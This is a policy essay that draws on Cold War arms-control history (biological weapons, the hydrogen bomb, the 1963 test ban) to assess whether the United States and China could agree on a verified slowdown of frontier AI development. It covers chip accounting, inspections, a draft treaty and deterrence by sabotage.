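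## What happened when armed rivals held back

According to the argument from rivalry, if one armed rival holds back, the other will press on and gain by it. The Cold War offers a rough test. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own, rejected its scientists' advice not to build the hydrogen bomb, and joined a halt to nuclear tests that lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons, built its own hydrogen bomb and was the first to resume testing. It therefore pressed on much as predicted, but the prediction that it would gain by doing so does not hold up well.

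### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention against developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

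Nixon's government thought it was losing little by giving up germ weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, and a change in the wind can ruin an attack. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It had a reason to discourage germ weapons everywhere, since a country too poor to build an atomic bomb might be able to afford them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that Nixon wanted such countries to believe that germ weapons had little military use. This was misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The review adds that the government was also facing heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

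The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they began to understand the scale of the programme only when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

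Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their own programme better.

The Soviet Union did not copy Nixon's restraint on biological weapons, and cheated for two decades. It gained no visible advantage over the United States, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The known victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens. That was partly luck, since by Alibek's account the programme also produced smallpox, which could have spread around the world if it had escaped. But the programme was much older than Nixon's decision, and nothing suggests that an American stockpile of biological weapons would have made it safer.

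### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to develop it. The committee gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years but unanimously advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

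Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that its power had no upper limit and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They wrote that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. They also hoped that the country could set an example by limiting the means of war.

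The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to make the same pledge. They thought it could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test explosion from afar, and the committee had explained that nobody could be sure of a design without exploding it. The same report recommended work on battlefield atomic weapons and a study of how to produce more material for bombs, so neither group was proposing disarmament.

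McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described what happened next in The New York Review of Books. The commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, Truman asked his three senior advisers on the matter whether the Russians could build the weapon. They nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

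The Soviet government was making the same decision. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov (1996) reports that a Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that the government ordered a full programme on 26 February. Soviet theorists had been studying the problem since 1946, so his directive did not start their work.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
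| Order for a full programme | January to March 1950 | February 1950 |
| Large bomb partly powered by fusion | Skipped this step | August 1953 (0.4 megatons) |
| First test of a design with no upper limit | November 1952 (10 megatons) | November 1955 (1.6 megatons) |
| First such bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 (15 megatons) | November 1955 (the same bomb) |

The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States if its 1953 bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years behind if it doesn't. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that Americans had political reasons to care about the label, because a close race suggested that Oppenheimer's doubts had put the country in danger.

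Stalin would almost certainly not have matched American restraint. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not understand why Oppenheimer expected Stalin to, and Bundy found that Oppenheimer never gave a solid reason. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on in either case.

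Without the American tests, the Soviet programme might have carried on more slowly. A month after the American test of 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, told its scientists to "marshal every effort". The American test of March 1954 then convinced them that a much better design existed, and by the end of April they had found one. American success was speeding up the Soviet programme, and the leaders in AI may be speeding up their followers in the same way. But Goncharov also shows that Soviet scientists were looking for such a design before the 1952 test, and Wellerstein and Geist think they learned much of what they needed from their own 1953 bomb. They would probably have succeeded without the American example, but later.

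Herbert York (1975), a former head of an American weapons laboratory, estimated in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* how the advisers' policy would have affected the timing of the American and Soviet bombs. He supposed that the United States waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then rushed to build its own bomb, which it would have tested between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its bomb in November 1955, leaving the United States somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. He thought it more likely that the Soviet Union, with no American test to learn from, would have needed until 1957 or 1958.

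York argued that even in the worst case, a United States that delayed the H-bomb would have had a half-megaton atomic bomb and far more weapons than the Soviet Union. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American atomic bombs and 200 Soviet ones. York also saw a small chance of a much better outcome. The delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

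York's dates assume that American scientists would have found the key idea about as quickly in a later programme. Wellerstein considers that an open question. Bundy accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president could have acted on it, because if the Soviet Union had seemed to get there first, the political damage would have been enormous. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given.

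Bundy thought the real mistake was that nobody gave Truman a third option, a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have kept working on the theory while watching for the other's test explosions. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, but there is no record that anyone asked them to explain further. Few people were allowed to know about the debate, and the advisers left the lobbying to their opponents. Neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

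### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The two countries did agree to stop testing eight years later, when both already had hydrogen bombs. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958. People around the world had come to fear the radioactive fallout, especially after the American test of March 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

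In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. The American government came under strong pressure to respond, and in August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through last tests before the halt began that autumn. Eisenhower hoped to improve his country's image, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told him a halt would do the United States little harm. The panel expected American weapons to be ahead in nearly every weight class by the end of 1958, and thought a test ban would help preserve that lead. The Pentagon disagreed and kept pressing for more tests.

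Negotiators then tried to make the halt permanent but could not agree on inspections. Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. By the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to visit about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union usually offered three.

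If inspectors picked tremors at random, 20 visits a year would give them a 20% chance of catching any one secret test and an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one in a series of ten. With three visits, the chance of catching at least one of the ten would be only 26%. Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds. Some American officials argued that even an imperfect system would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted certainty.

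Secrecy made compromise harder on both sides. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, so his refusal did not prove he meant to cheat. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made inspection seem less reliable than it was. Its work was so classified that several years passed before a review found the error.

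The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961) gave several reasons. Soviet commanders wanted to test new weapons, and Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West during a crisis over Berlin. Soviet leaders had probably also expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. They had some grounds for expecting this, because on 8 August the White House had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *August 1961*. But Soviet workers had already been preparing test sites for many months.

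The surprise did little immediate harm. According to the estimate, the new tests were very unlikely to give the Soviet Union usable weapons within the next few months. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring. More than 200 explosions took place in 1961 and 1962, so both sides soon made up for some of the tests they had missed.

In August 1963 the three governments finally signed a treaty that avoided the dispute over inspections. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could detect without entering another's territory, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs accepted it after Kennedy agreed to their conditions on testing and monitoring.

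The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again after signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The treaty survived some possible breaches, when underground explosions released radioactive dust. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that kept the two superpowers' complaints out of public view. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success, but it did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

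### What carries over to AI

The United States could give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and York thought it could have waited to build a hydrogen bomb for a similar reason. A country that came second in AI would still have any nuclear weapons it already had. These would probably deter an invasion by a rival with better AI, but they would be much less useful against cyberattacks or economic pressure, which few governments would risk a nuclear war to stop. They would be useless if AI helped the rival find and destroy them. Whether a government can safely slow down therefore depends on what its rival could do with a few months' lead that nuclear weapons would not deter.

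A lead of a few months could also matter more in AI than it did in 1955. York was relaxed about such a gap because a country needs a long time to turn one successful test into a large arsenal. A company can copy a finished model to its other data centres within hours, limited mainly by how many chips it has. America's larger share of the world's compute would therefore protect it much as its larger stock of atomic bombs did.

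AI experiments give off no signal comparable to that of a nuclear explosion. In this respect, an AI laboratory is more like Biopreparat, which could hide weapons work behind medical research. The 1963 treaty suggests starting with activities that outsiders can already see, such as model releases, and leaving harder methods of checking until later. But companies that agreed to delay releases could keep using their newest models internally, just as governments moved their nuclear tests underground after the treaty.

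A government that slows down alone shouldn't expect its rival to trust its motives. Soviet scientists did not believe Nixon, and Chinese state media have already described the American slowdown plan as containment. The 1963 treaty didn't need much trust, because each side could check the other's compliance itself. The two governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba ten months earlier. Both also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, with Kennedy worrying most about China and Khrushchev about West Germany. The United States and China might find a similar common interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states.

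The closest precedents differ most from frontier AI in their commercial stakes. Oppenheimer's committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so no company would lose customers if the government did without it. Truman could also start or stop the programme with one order, because a government commission ran it. A president who wanted to stop a frontier AI model would need legal power over a private company and would take a useful product away from millions of people. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, but he adds that AI lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban other weapons.

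Foreigners can test a rival's models once they are released commercially, but commercial use also makes cheating harder to recognise. An AI company has real civilian customers, whereas Biopreparat's civilian purpose was largely a cover story. The company can use the same chips to serve those customers and to train a model for the army.

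## What a verified slowdown by both countries would take

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but neither government committed to slowing down. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the first round of talks between officials, in May 2024, to "setting up the table" because it produced no major agreement. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their later agreements could help both governments deal with an accident, but don't limit how fast either country builds AI.

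### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At the September summit in Washington, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement described the same dialogue and channel. The statement also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

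If AI agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to ask whether it was an attack or an accident. But the fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

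The two governments differ more about where the talks should lead. In May a Chinese spokesperson said the countries needed to work together to "improve the governance of AI". In September Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, Parekh reported. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same split in November. Xi called for cooperation without offering to slow down, though, and the Chinese spokesperson also wanted the two countries to promote AI's development.

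At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the commitment will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

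Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had wanted this gap closed.

Specialists disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development, even if they also place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects the talks to produce at most a way for the two governments to manage a crisis.

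### What a mutual limit has to settle

Suppose the two governments did decide to slow down, and agreed that for six months no company in either country would start a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. They would still have to settle five matters:

1. **The activity.** This agreement limits training. Others could limit the compute that companies put into research, the use of new models to build their successors, or releases. Outsiders can see releases most easily, but limiting them does least to slow research.
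2. **The threshold.** A company could split one large run into several smaller ones unless the rule added up all the training that goes into a model.
3. **Declarations.** Each government would have to tell the other where its large data centres are, which chips they contain and what training it expects there. Leaving out military sites would give both an obvious place to cheat.
4. **Inspection.** Neither country would rely on auditors paid by the other's companies, so each would want its own inspectors or a joint body. The agreement would also have to protect trade and military secrets from them.
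5. **Breaches.** The agreement must say who decides that a country has cheated, and how quickly. The simplest penalty is for the other country to resume training, but this helps only if it finds out in time.

The governments would also have to decide whether the limits should be equal. The same ceiling on each training run would still leave the United States with several times as much compute as China, and China might refuse to stay second. Unequal limits can also cause resentment. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese naval officers came to see this as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

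### How each side could check

The most detailed verification plan is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The plan combines several methods because each has gaps.

| Method | What it can show | What exists now | What it misses |
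|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who bought how many AI chips | Sales records, but no international register | Smuggled chips, and chips that a country makes and hides at home |
| Data-centre detection | Where the large sites are | Satellites, data on power use and spying | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| On-site evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Evaluators whom companies such as Anthropic invite, but none from a rival country | Undeclared sites |
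| Records of training runs | What the chips at a declared site did | Companies' own logs, but no agreed way for a rival to check them | False entries, and better algorithms |

Chip accounting is practical because few companies make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the main processors. Inspectors could start from their sales records and ask each buyer where the chips are. But the $3 billion of chips that smugglers reportedly moved through Malaysia would amount to nearly 100,000 H100s at the draft's price of about $31,000 each. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as a unit of computing power.)

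How much a hidden site matters depends on its size and on the limit. Sixteen H100s would take two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, by the draft's estimate. The table extends that estimate to larger sites, assuming they run equally efficiently, and includes the draft's assessment of how easily others could find them.

| H100s at the site | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
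|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years | 200 years |

Two governments could check a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than a near-total halt. To break a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a few months, a country would need a site so large that others would probably notice it. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks at a site that others might miss. Newer chips make checking harder because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

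Inspectors also need to know what the chips at declared sites are doing. An operator could give inspectors a log of every job, and they could rerun randomly chosen parts of those jobs to see whether the results match. They could also compare the log with the site's electricity use and network traffic. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running it for customers does, so slow cables between the chips can make large-scale training impractical.

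Small errors in these records could conceal a large amount of computation. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can carry out about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A secret run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 4% of that capacity, and an operator might blame the shortfall on faulty chips or failed jobs. The site could not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace some inspectors. The draft cites an estimate that developing chips that could resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need access to the buildings that house the chips, or the chips would have to stay off.

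### Better algorithms and automated research

All of these methods measure hardware or the work it does, so none would reveal that a researcher had found a better way to train a model. The draft estimates that such improvements cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a model that now takes 16 chips two years to train would take the same chips 81 days after two years of improvements, and nine days after four.

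Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. A threshold that looked safe before such a discovery might be much too high afterwards.

For this reason, the draft would restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

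AI's growing role in research has made this problem worse since the draft appeared. Inspectors can't interview thousands of AI agents about their intentions, and a model doing AI research may look from outside like one serving customers. The draft acknowledges that such work would be harder to monitor than training, but says the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Models now do much more AI research, so a limit on training alone would leave out more of what drives progress.

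### A treaty to halt development

The draft treaty would go well beyond a slowdown. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that capability, so the treaty limits computation instead.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
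| Permitted training above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it first |
| Anything smaller | Allowed without approval |

The ban would start with training runs a hundredth of the size at which California's frontier-model law applies. That threshold is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations that China's DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. People could keep using existing models, and exemptions could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

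Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared site and give a joint technical body a list of them. Each country would update its list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

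The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, even in a country that had never signed.

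The provisions on surprise inspections have a serious weakness. The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block one at its own site. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies or treat the refusal as evidence of cheating. If the council did approve an inspection, the inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, which is too little time to empty a large data centre unnoticed.

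Critics can also object that the treaty would require both governments to give up a technology they are competing to lead, possibly for decades. The draft admits that the political will for this doesn't exist, and that a halt would end America's lead, hurt industry and deprive people of useful AI. It therefore proposes building up to the treaty in stages. The first would include a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. In the second, the countries would open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.

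The 2026 agreements cover small parts of both stages. The military commitment resembles the declaration in the first stage, and the incident channel fits the second. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step because it would give each country a claim to check without requiring either to slow down.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain both countries without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI that could dominate it. The threatened country would first try to sabotage the project with covert cyberattacks, and if those failed, it might attack the data centre itself. Expecting this response should deter both sides from making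 an open bid for dominance.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the great powers from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

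Deterrence has the practical advantage of not requiring an agreement. But unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, this version requires a government to act before any harm occurs. The government has to judge from outside which project is about to become too dangerous, and it may often be wrong.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large data centres, and two are secretly working on AI that could let it dominate its rivals. Foreign intelligence has a 90% chance of flagging each dangerous site and a 5% chance of flagging each harmless one. It would flag about 50 harmless sites and, on average, fewer than two dangerous ones. Sending inspectors to the harmless sites would waste some time and cause some embarrassment, but bombing them could start a war.

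A government that expects sabotage also has reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. If it believes its project is nearly finished, it may rush to complete it before an attack. The draft treaty relies on the threat of force too, but it would first give both countries an agreed limit, inspectors and a chance to explain.

### A conditional pause, competition or a halt

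*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a pause only if it is global, verifiable and includes China, and that he warns against a delay by the United States alone. Yet the 60-to-90-day wait he wants in American law would bind American companies whatever China did. The two positions are consistent if the American lead over China is long enough for that wait but not for a longer pause, which is plausible but not certain.

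His condition also doesn't specify how much verification is enough. No method can rule out every small site, so anyone who insists on certainty will never accept a pause. A more useful test is whether a hidden project could get dangerously far ahead before inspectors found it. A country could accept some cheating at sites with 100 chips if it was confident it would find any with 10,000.

Bessent wants the two countries to keep competing while they cooperate on particular risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. After the Shenzhen summit, he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His approach requires little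 trust, and better testing in China would make everyone safer. But the two countries could share every test they have and still develop AI as fast as before. That seems to suit Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

The researchers who drafted the treaty want a halt to last until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and doubt that a five-year pause would be long enough. They agree with Amodei that an American pause alone would achieve little, and estimate that it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would gain only a couple of years unless it also restrained everyone else.

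### Would enforcement concentrate power?

Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would decide how much AI research the rest of the world could do. A Brazilian company would need permission from their inspectors for a medium-sized training run, even though Brazil might have no seat on the council. Officials could also question scientists, monitor where they worked and prohibit lines of research. In China, and perhaps elsewhere, the government could use these powers against its critics.

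The draft replies that the alternative would be worse, because if a company builds superintelligence without such a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. It also suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public reporting. This is a good answer for someone who thinks that superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it, but someone who thinks it is distant could object that the treaty would create extensive powers immediately to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

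Ending these powers could also be difficult. The treaty has no expiry date, and either the United States or China could veto an amendment that relaxed it. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. These terms would prevent a government from signing, catching up and then leaving. They would also make it hard for a government to leave if it came to believe, perhaps correctly, that the danger had passed.

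A temporary limit on only the largest training runs would require much less power over people. Inspectors could concentrate on very large data centres and leave most researchers alone, and the limit could expire unless both governments renewed it. But as algorithms improve, smaller sites will be able to train equally capable models, so the longer governments wait to set a limit, the more places and people they will have to watch to enforce it.
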